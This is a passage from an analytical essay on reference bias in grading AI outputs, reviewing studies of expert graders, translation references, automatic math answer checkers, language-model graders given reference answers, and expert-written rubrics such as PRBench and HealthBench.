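Epoch chose the tasks and set the standard, so its own way of working is part of what it was testing. A model might draw an accurate, readable chart in a style that Epoch would never publish. A newspaper might be happy with the chart, but Epoch would have to redraw it. Marking the chart down is fair if the task was to make one that Epoch could publish, but it would be reference bias if the task was only to present the data clearly. An expert's preferences can be a legitimate part of the task when the expert is the customer, but developers who want a model to be useful to everyone can't treat one customer's preferences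 as a general measure of quality.

A grader from any organisation should mark down a short research article that misses the main finding in its data. But an average score doesn't separate the marks a model lost for faults like that from the marks it lost for doing something differently from an Epoch researcher. To separate them, Epoch could ask researchers from another organisation to grade the same outputs and look at the cases where the two groups disagree.

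### Standards that experts can't fully explain

One way to look for the influence of an ideal answer is to ask experts for their criteria and check how much of their scoring those criteria explain. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried something like this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts, three from language technology research and six from the IT industry. The experts scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, judging six qualities including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Afterwards, they filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each quality and their reasoning about some example proposals.

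The researchers then tried to get a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each expert's exact scores. They edited the model's parameters to add information about the expert. With only the expert's background and a few scored examples, the model predicted between 20% and 39% of the scores correctly, depending on the expert. Adding the expert's stated criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts, left them unchanged for one and improved them slightly for the other. In the worst case, accuracy fell from about 32% to 18%. Adding the experts' reasoning about examples didn't solve the problem.

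Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't easily put into words. That knowledge could include an ideal answer, as it may have for the doctors who seldom mentioned their own methods while thinking aloud about medical students.

The result is weak evidence about the experts, though, because a small model may be unable to apply a criterion that a person would apply easily, and the editing method was designed to change facts, not standards of judgement. The experts also described their criteria after scoring, so they may have been explaining their scores in hindsight. A better test would be to have other experts apply the stated criteria, then compare their scores with the original ones.

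Even the same expert's standard can shift. When the researchers asked experts to score some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. These percentages are all multiples of an eighth, so they could come from as few as eight scores and are weak evidence. But if shifts of a point are common, we can learn very little about the cardiologist from a single 4 for the lisinopril answer and a single 5 for the amlodipine answer. She would have to show the same preference over many pairs of answers before we could rule out inconsistency.

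### The expert's own answer is usually missing

To measure reference bias directly, a study needs a record of the expert's own answer, a score for the quality of each output, and outputs known to be equally good. None of these studies has all three. Yi and colleagues and Ryan and colleagues recorded doctors' first answers but then measured whether the doctors changed their decisions. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* also compares how 50 doctors planned care for a patient with chest pain before and after they received AI advice. Gaube and colleagues collected quality scores for identical advice, but not the doctors' prior diagnoses. The experts in GDPval judged quality without first doing the tasks themselves.

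The claim that experts give lower scores to valid AI outputs that differ from their own answers is an inference. It is based on evidence that professionals trust advice more when it agrees with them, and that peer reviewers behave similarly. I expect some effect of this kind in ratings of AI, but none of these experiments gives a reliable estimate of its size.

Researchers could use GDPval to test for reference bias with a reasonable amount of work. Each task comes with one professional's deliverable. A second professional could do the same task without seeing it. Researchers could then keep the tasks where independent experts judged the two deliverables equally good but clearly different, and have both professionals grade AI outputs that resembled one deliverable or the other. If each professional consistently favoured outputs that resembled their own work, and independent experts saw no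 difference in quality, that would be good evidence of reference bias. At seven hours a task, the extra deliverables for 100 tasks would take about 700 hours of professional work, not counting the grading.

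## What a written reference answer does to human and automatic graders

A researcher can't see or replace the ideal answer in a grader's head, but can easily change a written reference answer while keeping the output the same. Translation suits this kind of test well because most sentences have many correct translations, and some collections contain several professional translations of the same text.

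### Four references for the same translations

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, took 100 Chinese news sentences that software and four teams of professionals had each translated into English. Twenty native English speakers, all translators or language researchers, scored the software's translations without seeing the Chinese. They were split into four groups of five, and each group saw a different professional translation as its reference. They rated how much of the reference's meaning the software's translation expressed, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("all"). Five other people who could read Chinese compared the same software translations with the original text.

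For one sentence, the software produced "But all this is beyond the control of you." The table shows the four references for that sentence, the scores the output received, and each group's average for all 100 sentences. The last column is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reference for the example | Score for the example | Group's average score | BLEU, all sentences |
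|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "But all this is beyond your control." | 3.4 | 1.98 | 0.165 |
| 2. "However, you cannot choose yourself." | 2.0 | 2.34 | 0.137 |
| 3. "However, not everything is up to you to decide." | 2.0 | 2.56 | 0.168 |
| 4. "But you can't choose that." | 2.8 | 2.74 | 0.106 |

How closely the software's version matched the reference seems to have affected its score for this sentence. Raters given reference 1, which is nearly identical to the software's version, scored it 1.4 points above their usual level, while the groups given references 2 and 3 scored it below theirs. But Fomicheva and Specia chose this example to illustrate the bias, and the references don't all mean quite the same thing. "Not everything is up to you" implies that some things are, so a rater had reason to say the software's version missed part of that meaning.

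The groups' average scores did not track how closely their references matched the software's wording. The group given Reference 4 scored the translations highest, although that reference shared the fewest word sequences with them. The lowest scores came from the group given Reference 1, which shared far more. One possible reason is that a fuller reference contains more meaning for a translation to miss. A reference may therefore make graders harsher or more lenient overall without making them favour similar wording.

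Fomicheva and Specia based their main conclusion, that the reference strongly biases raters, on how much raters agreed with each other. Kappa averaged 0.20 for two raters with the same reference, 0.16 for two with different references, and 0.19 for raters who worked from the Chinese original. Fomicheva and Specia recommended judging translations against the original text rather than a reference.

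### A reanalysis and a new test

A gap of 0.03 in kappa is small, and Fomicheva and Specia's conclusion depended on confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) found in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* that these intervals were too narrow. Fomicheva and Specia had calculated them from only 50 samples, each containing 20 pairs of raters instead of the full set, and had made further errors in drawing the samples and reading off the limits. After Ma and colleagues corrected the errors, the intervals overlapped. The agreement figures are therefore weak evidence of bias, though the overlap doesn't prove that the gap is zero.

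The reference probably affected the scores, unless the groups of raters already differed in severity. Fomicheva and Specia don't say that they assigned people to groups at random. Ma and colleagues also argued that the group averages prove nothing, because the highest and lowest were 0.76 points apart, while individual raters who shared a reference differed by up to 0.97. This comparison isn't quite fair, because an average of five people should vary much less than one person's scores. Judging by the spread within the groups, chance would typically put the highest and lowest of four such averages about 0.3 points apart, and would produce a gap of 0.76 only once or twice in a hundred experiments.

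For their own test, Ma and colleagues wanted a measure of quality that didn't depend on an ordinary reference, so they asked professional translators to correct the software's 100 English sentences, looking only at the Chinese original and the software's version. A corrected version differs from the output only where the output was wrong, so comparing the two shouldn't penalise a valid choice of words. Crowd workers then scored each output from 0 to 100, once against an ordinary reference and, in a separate round, against its corrected version. The researchers averaged at least 15 ratings for each score and repeated the test with 70 translations from English to Spanish.

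Ma and colleagues found almost no outputs that scored well against a corrected version of themselves but badly against the ordinary reference. Some outputs would have done so if raters penalised valid wordings that differed from the reference. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for Chinese to English and 0.854 for English to Spanish. BLEU, an automatic metric that rewards matching words, correlated at only 0.399 and 0.588 with the scores against the corrected versions.

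One of the few exceptions in the Spanish test is a clear case of a valid translation scoring poorly because it differed in meaning from the reference. The software translated "A straightforward man" as "Un hombre sencillo", roughly an unpretentious man, while the reference was "Un hombre sincero", a sincere man. Ma and colleagues considered both translations correct, but reasonably replied that a single case doesn't establish a general problem.

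These high correlations rule out a very large penalty, but not a moderate one. Suppose the true quality of the outputs has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the penalty for differing from the reference has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to quality. The correlation between quality and the penalised scores would then be

$$r = \frac{20}{\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.89$$

Ma and colleagues found roughly the same result. The real penalty must have been smaller than in this example, because ordinary inconsistency between raters also lowers a correlation. But even a five-point penalty could decide which of two equally good outputs wins a comparison.

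Both experiments also used translations that were often bad. Even the most generous group in the 2016 experiment gave an average of 2.74, between "little" and "much" of the meaning. Most of the outputs weren't valid alternative translations, and large differences in quality could easily hide a small effect of wording. Neither paper reports a better test that the same data would allow, which is to subtract each group's average from its scores and check, sentence by sentence, whether the group with the closest reference gave the highest score.

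The evidence suggests that changing the reference can change people's scores, but that people are fairly good at recognising the same meaning in different words. They may do worse when a valid answer differs in meaning from the reference, as with the two Spanish phrases. The same could happen when a cardiologist scores an output of lisinopril against a reference of amlodipine, because the output is a different recommendation, not a paraphrase.

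### When the reference is typical or mediocre

Software that compares words is much worse than people at recognising a paraphrase. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) studied how this affects translations that depart from the usual style. Professional translators often keep the order and structure of the original sentence. A system that writes more natural German will therefore share fewer word sequences with a typical reference, even if its translation is better.

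Freitag and colleagues asked linguists to paraphrase existing German references as much as possible without changing their meaning. For the English headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle", the existing reference kept the English order, while one paraphrase began with the problems of Harlem's churches and ended with the silent bells.

The researchers then scored three translation systems against both kinds of reference. One was trained only on paired English and German sentences. Another added an automatic editor to make its German more natural, and the third was also trained on German text that software had translated back into English. The table gives BLEU scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

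| | Sentence pairs only | With automatic editor | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating, out of 100 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU with the ordinary reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU with the paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

The worst system scored highest against the ordinary reference. All three scored in the right order against the paraphrased reference, although the gaps of 0.2 points are too small to mean much alone. A larger comparison, of 22 systems entered in a 2019 translation competition, gives better support. BLEU agreed with human raters on which of two systems was better for about 86% of pairs when it used the ordinary reference, and about 90% when it used the paraphrased one. For the 2018 competition, agreement rose from about 88% to 96%.

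Paraphrased references worked better even though human raters considered them slightly less accurate than the originals (81.8 against 85.3). This was partly because systems no longer gained points for stock phrases. The winning system's most frequent match with the original reference was the German for "he said", with its punctuation, while its most frequent matches with the paraphrased reference were names and facts, such as the magnitude of an earthquake.

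Adding a second ordinary reference barely helped. BLEU with two ordinary references ordered about 88% of pairs correctly, and adding both paraphrases didn't improve on this. Freitag and colleagues explain that independent translators share the habit of following the original's structure, so scoring against a second translation tends to favor the same style. Similarly, cardiologists who all start patients on amlodipine would never recommend lisinopril, however many references they wrote.

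This work is dated, since it tested machine translation systems from 2018 and 2019 and mainly used a metric that counts word matches. Paraphrased references also helped the more flexible metrics of the time, which compare meanings numerically. One of these, Yisi-1, ordered 92% of pairs correctly with paraphrased references, up from 89%.

A reference can also be a poor standard because it isn't a very good answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) mixed human-written references with outputs from four language models of that period. The tasks were summarising news articles, describing products and explaining how to do things. Crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 5 without knowing which ones were references.

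Hosking and colleagues write that the references received the lowest scores, but their figures support this for only one of two groups of raters. Raters who had first checked each text for errors gave the references an average of 3.50 and the models 3.51 to 3.77, so the references came last by 0.01 points. Raters who gave only an overall score put the references third of five, with 3.62. Both groups rated the references about as highly as the models' outputs, but below those of the best model.

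The raters weren't experts, and the same paper found that crowd workers overlook more factual errors in text that sounds confident, so they may have undervalued the references. But if a model can write a better answer than the reference, a grader who rewards closeness to the reference will take marks off for the improvement. With older references, this problem has probably grown since 2023 because models have improved.

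### Correct answers that fail an automatic check

Developers who train models on mathematics often use a rule-based checker, a program that extracts a model's final answer and applies fixed rules to decide whether it equals the reference answer. If the checker rejects "180 minutes" because the reference answer is "3 hours", that is a false negative, and about as pure a case of reference bias as a grader can produce. The two answers are equal, so neither a hidden flaw nor a sincere disagreement about quality can explain the rejection, as it might when translators judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

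In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with three popular checkers. They collected 8,000 model answers to problems from four training datasets and used GPT-4o to judge which were correct. GPT-4o's judgments closely matched human ones on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average.

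A grader needs to know the context to accept some of the correct answers that get rejected, such as 0.5π for 90° in a geometry problem. Others require only a little flexibility about how the answer is written. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a problem whose answer is the whole numbers from −2 to 2 and from 10 to 14. A model listed these numbers in two groups, and two of three rule-based checkers marked it wrong. The same two rejected a correct formula that used different letters from the reference.

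The table compares the rates from several tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports the two figures for MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| Checker | Problems | Correct answers rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, average | Mathematics, four sets | 14% | Huang and colleagues |
| Rule-based, worst result | Difficult mathematics | 22% | Huang and colleagues |
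| Rule-based | General science | 53% | Huang and colleagues |
| Rule-based | MATH-500 | 10.4% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 16.2% | Gupta and Joshi |

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, finding that 38.5% of the answers the checker rejected were correct (87,000 of 226,000). The abstract seems to apply this figure to all of a model's answers rather than only the rejected ones. The model produced about a million answers in total, so the checker wrongly rejected roughly 10% of the correct ones, in line with the other results. Xu and colleagues traced most of these errors to answers that contained ordinary words. The next most common cause was differences in formatting and notation, such as writing a range as an interval instead of an inequality.

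An automatic checker's configuration can greatly affect which correct answers it accepts. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused most of one configuration's failures. A model's score may therefore fall because it writes its answers differently, even if it gets just as many right.

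A language model can recognise many equivalent answers that fixed rules miss, but replacing the rules with one doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Huang and colleagues gave language models the answers that one rule-based checker had rejected. A general-purpose model accepted 59% of the correct ones, and the best model trained for checking accepted 86%. But about 10% of the answers that the trained model accepted were wrong. In the MATH-500 test, the language model rejected more correct answers than the rules did and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, whereas the rules accepted none.

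These rates probably understate the problem for professional work. Xu and colleagues note that developers often leave out problems whose answers are hard to check by rule, so the tests contain disproportionately many short answers with one correct value. If programs reject a tenth of correct numbers and formulas even on these tests, fixed rules would not work for matching a treatment plan to a reference. Developers use language models to grade that kind of output.

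### What an expert's reference adds

A language model that grades an answer may not know the right answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether an expert's reference answer makes up for this. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, and the researchers took 40 more, on mathematics and reasoning, from an existing test. Six language models answered the 200 questions, and people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then graded the answers under different conditions.

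In one task, the grading model had to pick the correct one of two answers to the same question. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders (kappa), split by whether GPT-4o had earlier answered the question correctly.

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
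| The expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Expert reference answers improved GPT-4o's grading slightly on questions it could already answer correctly, and greatly on questions it couldn't. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with expert references than GPT-4o could without them.

The middle row is similar to the case of an expert who grades outputs against their own answer. Using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference improved the grading when that answer was right, but when it was wrong, agreement with people fell from 0.30 to 0.16, although the margins of error overlap slightly. As with the expert in the earlier calculation, grading against your own answer makes sense only if you are likely to be right.

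Krumdick and colleagues also edited the expert references to lead to a wrong result. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the five graders was 0.69 with the expert's reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong one. A reference taken from an unrelated question gave 0.50, no worse than having no reference. References that GPT-4o had written and people had confirmed as correct gave 0.61, so whether the reference was right mattered more than whether a person wrote it. Model-written references must be checked, however, because Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15 of the 40 that came with the existing test.

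The graders in this experiment are old models, and a current one could probably answer more of the questions without help. A more basic limitation is that the finance professionals deliberately wrote questions with one clear answer. One question was how leasing telephones for two years, for payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000, affects a company's accounts after nine months. The expense is $21,000 ÷ 2 × 9/12 = $7,875, and any other figure is wrong. When every correct answer has to match the reference on the main point, a grader that relies on the reference can't unfairly reject a different conclusion. The human graders could also see the expert's reference, so some of their agreement with the models could come from relying on it.

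### Credit for following the reference's method

Even a correct reference can mislead a grader. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,056 pairs of answers, covering several kinds of task, in which one answer was known to be better. A language model wrote a reference for each question. A second model then rewrote the weaker answer to resemble the reference, with instructions not to improve its content.

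| Grader | Original answers, no reference | Original answers, with reference | Rewritten answers, no reference | Rewritten answers, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2% | 74.0% | 59.7% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 72.9% | 64.3% | 59.8% |

The percentages show how often each grader judged the pairs correctly. A reference improved accuracy on the original answers but reduced it on the rewritten ones. Most of the drop on the rewritten answers came from the rewriting itself, which lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 9.5 points even without a reference. The rewritten answers may have been more persuasive in general, or some may really have improved. Adding the reference lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by another 1.7 points and DeepSeek-R1's by another 4.5.

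Li and colleagues also tested mathematics, using official solutions to Olympiad problems as the references. The grader had to find the mistake in a flawed solution. The researchers had a model rewrite each flawed solution to use the official solution's theorems and style of proof, while keeping the mistake in the same step. After the rewriting, QwQ-32B, a model trained for long reasoning, missed 47% of the mistakes it had originally found, and DeepSeek-R1 missed 36%. Without rewriting, the rates were 11% and 8%.

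Li and colleagues call this "solution fixation", by which they mean penalising valid solutions that differ from the reference, but their test measures how much credit flawed solutions gain by following the reference. The two errors may well have the same cause, since a grader that takes a familiar method as a sign of quality would probably also count an unfamiliar one against a solution. But this experiment doesn't show that a correct proof by another method would lose marks. Rewriting could also have made the mistakes harder for a grader with no reference to find, as it seems to have done in the first experiment.

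The results for fiction are harder to interpret. When the researchers added important events from the reference dialogue to role-playing dialogues, DeepSeek-R1 raised its score substantially in 43% of cases, compared with 13% for unaltered dialogues. Some of those events may have improved the story, which would justify a higher score.

The findings of *No Free Labels* and *Curse of Knowledge* are compatible because a reference gives a grader both the right answer, which the grader may not know, and one particular way of reaching and presenting it. In the earlier score equation, a reference can reduce the random error $\varepsilon$ and increase the reference bias $\lambda$ at the same time. The finance questions mostly show the reduction in error, because answers that differ from the reference on the main point are wrong. The rewritten solutions show the bias, because the researchers made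 them similar to the reference without making them correct.

Average accuracy can easily hide the bias. Suppose a grader without a reference judges 70% of answers correctly. With one, it judges 95% correctly if the answer uses the reference's method, but only 50% if the answer uses another. If one answer in ten uses another method, overall accuracy rises from 70% to 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. Even if half of the answers used another method, the reference would still raise overall accuracy. A developer who looked only at that figure would be right to add the reference, but might not notice that the grader now does no better than chance on answers that use another method.

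## Rubrics written from an expert's ideal answer

A rubric may still introduce reference bias, even though the grader doesn't compare the output with another answer, because the criteria can come from an ideal answer. Katya and the other contractors at Mercor based their criteria on one they had just written.

### From an ideal answer to a list of criteria

Suppose an American company has sold machinery to a German customer for €2 million, which the customer will pay in six months. The company's costs are in dollars, so it will lose money if the euro falls before then. It asks a chatbot how to protect itself, and a corporate treasurer writes a rubric for grading the reply.

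The treasurer first works out her own answer. She would use a forward contract, an agreement with a bank to exchange currencies on a future date at a rate fixed today. If a euro now costs $1.10, and six months' interest is 1% on euros and 2% on dollars, the bank should offer about 1.10 × 1.02 ÷ 1.01 = $1.1109 per euro. The company would receive $2,221,782. She would add that the company must still deliver the euros if its customer pays late, and that it should ask more than one bank for a price.

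After writing an ideal answer, the expert lists its features, turns each into a statement that a grader can mark true or false, and decides how many points each statement is worth.

Suppose the chatbot recommends a loan instead. The company borrows €1,980,198 today, changes it into $2,178,218 and deposits the dollars for six months. With interest, the deposit grows to $2,221,782 and the debt to €2 million, which the customer's payment covers. The company ends up with as many dollars as the forward contract would have given it. The two methods give the same result because traders could profit from any gap between them until it closed.

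The table shows the treasurer's original rubric, her rewrite based on the purpose of each criterion, and the loan answer's points under both.

| Points | First version | Loan answer | Rewritten version | Loan answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Recommends a six-month forward contract | 0 | Recommends a transaction that fixes the dollar value of the payment | 10 |
| 5 | Calculates the forward rate, about $1.111 per euro | 0 | Shows how to calculate that dollar value | 5 |
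| 5 | States that the company will receive about $2.22 million | 5 | Unchanged | 5 |
| 3 | Warns that the company will still owe the bank euros if the customer pays late | 3 | Unchanged | 3 |
| 2 | Advises asking more than one bank for a price | 2 | Unchanged | 2 |
| 25 | Total | 10 | Total | 25 |

The forward contract scores 25 under both versions, while the loan scores 10 under the first and 25 under the second. The loan loses 15 points under the first version for a single difference because the treasurer turned her choice of method into two criteria. A company close to its borrowing limit would have good reason to prefer the forward contract, but the question doesn't include a borrowing limit.

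The rewritten version also catches a mistake that the first one misses. An answer that told the company to use a forward contract to buy €2 million, rather than sell it, would double the company's risk but still meet the criterion "recommends a six-month forward contract".

Rewriting works only if the treasurer describes the purpose correctly. A third answer might recommend a put option, which for a fee gives the company the right to sell its euros at a set rate. This protects against a fall in the euro, as the company asked, but it doesn't fix the dollar value, because the company still benefits if the euro rises. The answer would lose 10 points unless the treasurer changed "fixes the dollar value" to "guarantees a minimum dollar value".

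### Why experts write specific criteria

The treasurer had good reasons to name the forward contract. Anyone can check whether an answer contains those words, but a grader needs to know some finance to see that a loan has the same effect. Automatic graders may also have very little information. In *Rubricon*, a study of rubrics written by language models, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) gave their grader only the answer and one criterion at a time, without the question. Such a grader can't judge whether a different method would suit this company just as well.

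Specific criteria also catch omissions. A grader giving one overall score might be impressed by a fluent reply with a correct calculation and not notice that it never mentions late payment. The fourth criterion makes the grader check every answer for the warning, which should reduce the uneven scrutiny that Mahoney found among reviewers.

Some requirements have no valid alternative. If a tenant has 30 days to appeal against an eviction, a rubric for legal advice should name the 30 days, because "mentions the relevant deadline" would let a grader accept a wrong deadline. The treasurer, however, chose the forward contract from several methods that work. Both kinds of requirement look the same on a list, so a grader who doesn't know the field can't tell them apart.

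### What agreement on criteria establishes

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a finance and law test from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. For the test, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions based on their work or on what clients ask them. The expert who wrote each question also wrote a rubric for it with 10 to 30 criteria, and the rubrics contain 19,356 criteria in all.

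The experts first chose one of six levels of importance for a criterion, then a weight within that level. "Critically important" criteria earn 8 to 10 points, "important" ones 4 to 7 and "slightly important" ones 1 to 3. Three matching levels of negative weight, down to −10, penalise faults such as discussing a section of the tax code that doesn't apply. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

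$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

An answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1. Experts were told to make the criteria together "thorough enough to cover all aspects of a perfect response". An expert who follows this instruction will probably picture one perfect response, although many of these questions must have several.

Akyürek and colleagues tried to keep personal taste out of the rubrics. They encouraged experts to name the country or state in their questions, partly because this makes the criteria less subjective. A second expert reviewed and edited each task. Experts who hadn't written the task then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and they agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

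These experts were judging whether a criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task. "Recommends a six-month forward contract" meets all three standards, because it is clear, forward contracts do protect against currency losses, and the company asked how to do that. A second treasurer could agree with the criterion and still think the loan just as good. The 93.9% is therefore evidence that the criteria contain few mistakes, but not that an answer is worse if it fails to meet them. To test that, researchers would have to show experts pairs of answers that differ only in whether they meet a criterion and ask which is better.

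Under PRBench's definitions, an answer could be acceptable and still lose every point from criteria weighted 7 or less. "Important" criteria strengthen a response but are "not strictly required for it to be acceptable", and "slightly important" ones are optional improvements. The best models of late 2025 scored about 0.5, which Akyürek and colleagues interpret as substantial room for improvement. Some of the missing half must reflect real errors, since models often made wrong legal or financial judgements. Some of it could also come from good answers that took an approach the rubric didn't list, and the scores don't distinguish these from errors.

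One published example has criteria of both kinds. A bank asks how to keep enough easily sold assets to satisfy its regulator after a market shock, without selling assets in a hurry. An answer earns 10 points only if it gives all four of the expert's steps for responding to early warnings, and 7 points only if it uses the bank's borrowing arrangements in the expert's order. It can earn another 7 by mentioning any two of six ways to adjust the timing of payments. This last criterion allows for a treasurer who works differently. The first two are fair if the full set of steps and the order matter, but another expert could judge whether they do only by considering a plan that leaves out a step or changes the order.

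### HealthBench and the agreement between doctors

PRBench took its scoring method from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Their rubrics cover 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Shah, a researcher on another medical test, told Fierce Healthcare that grading answers against criteria written by doctors was "a very good way" to evaluate them.

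To check HealthBench's grading, OpenAI had doctors judge whether models' answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, by 186 doctors. In nearly all cases two doctors judged the same answer on the same criterion, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time. Doctors marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two doctors who guessed at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases, compared with the actual 77.5%. This gives a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of roughly 0.36. In PRBench, two experts who applied the same rubrics had a kappa of 0.59.

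Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how generous or severe doctors were overall accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. About 82% was specific to the case. As in the study of occupational therapy students, the case-specific part combines any reference bias with random error.

Doctors disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out information, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain. They also disagreed in 13% of cases where the conversation was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain. This may be because a criterion can require only that the chatbot acknowledge the uncertainty, and doctors who prefer different treatments can still agree on whether it did. Criteria that called for more of a value judgement produced more disagreement, but the wording of the criterion and the length of the answer together explained only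 about 1% of the disagreement.

A bigger limitation is that all these judgements concern just 34 general criteria that HealthBench uses in many conversations, such as asking for missing information or referring emergencies. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI summaries, counted 41,180 criteria in its sample, and 35,028 of them (85%) were criteria that doctors had each written for a single conversation. The agreement figures therefore leave out the criteria most likely to name one doctor's preferred drug or test.

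### How doctors' own answers score

Answers written by doctors score badly under HealthBench's rubrics, which would be surprising if the rubrics rewarded the answers that doctors have in mind. In OpenAI's first comparison, with models from September 2024, doctors could improve a model's answer by editing it, but the answers they wrote without help scored lowest of all. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored doctors outright. After finding that the doctors' answers did not score highly under the rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues used them in their experiments only as example responses, not as ideal ones.

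Doctors' answers also scored lower than a model's on *HealthBench Professional*, a successor benchmark for questions that clinicians ask. It uses rubrics that at least three doctors wrote and revised together over three phases. Becker's reports in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that answers from doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians.

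Length is one likely reason. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chatbot-style replies. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, clinicians' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. A rubric with a dozen criteria favours the longer answer, because a doctor who mentions only the four points that matter most to a patient will miss most of the list. Doctors may also have written worse answers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a separate comparison in which one group of doctors wrote answers and another judged them against a model's. According to Patel, who writes a newsletter on AI in healthcare, the judges rated the model higher on accuracy and clarity as well as completeness. If doctors preferred the model's answers when judging them directly, the rubric can't be the whole explanation, though Patel suspects the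 judges were mostly rewarding good communication.

These results suggest that the rubrics describe a fuller answer than any one doctor would write. They don't settle whether the criteria favour one valid choice over another, because a brief answer loses points for omissions whichever drug it recommends.

With these rubrics, a low score is a poor guide to whether advice is wrong. In one HealthBench conversation, a user's friend has eaten peanuts and has a swollen throat, and the user asks whether over-the-counter medicine will do. Two models both replied that this was an emergency, told the user to call an ambulance immediately and recommended using an adrenaline injector if there was one. Tkachenko and colleagues report that the answers scored 0.21 and 0.34 under the doctors' rubric.

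Critics have focused on where the criteria come from. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the people who chose and weighted HealthBench's criteria didn't clearly explain why some matter more than others or link them to medical evidence. GAPS generates its own criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. This could help with the blood pressure question, because a guideline that lists several first-line drugs gives a rubric-writer no reason to insist on amlodipine. It would help less where a guideline names only one of several good options or doesn't cover the question.

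*ClinConsensus* puts even more weight on completeness. It has 30 criteria for every case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. An answer can miss up to 20 criteria and still earn credit, but a short answer that covered only the essentials could score 0.

### Criteria that turn differences into faults

Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI found the most direct evidence that choices made in an ideal answer can end up in a rubric. In their method, a language model drafts a rubric, adds what is missing and removes what is misleading. At one stage, they tried having a model compare a candidate answer with a correct answer written by an expert and list the candidate's flaws. A second model then turned any flaws the rubric didn't already cover into new criteria.

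The new criteria tended to "overfit to the expert response", turning its details and choices into requirements. Tkachenko and colleagues warn that such criteria could penalise valid alternatives just for being different, and they left the step out of their final method.

A model comparing the loan with the treasurer's answer could make this mistake because the most obvious difference is that the loan answer doesn't mention a forward contract, and the comparison doesn't show that the omission is harmless. But a language model wrote these criteria, and an expert who knew that the loan worked might not make the same mistake. Tkachenko and colleagues also give no figures for how often the problem arose. The finding is a reason to check criteria that come from comparing answers with an expert's, but it can't be used to estimate how many human-written criteria have this fault.

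The choice of rubric can make a large difference to results. Tkachenko and colleagues scored answers from eight models with their final rubrics and with rubrics written by experts. Across four sets of tasks, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.43, which was still higher than for any other automatic method they tested. The same program applied both rubrics, so a difference in graders can't explain the low correlation, although the program's inconsistency and the small differences between some answers would lower it. Experts' rubrics can also be flawed. Tkachenko and colleagues dropped one set of chemistry tasks because its expert-written criteria were vague or demanded inconsistent levels of numerical precision.

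### Nine ways a rubric can fail

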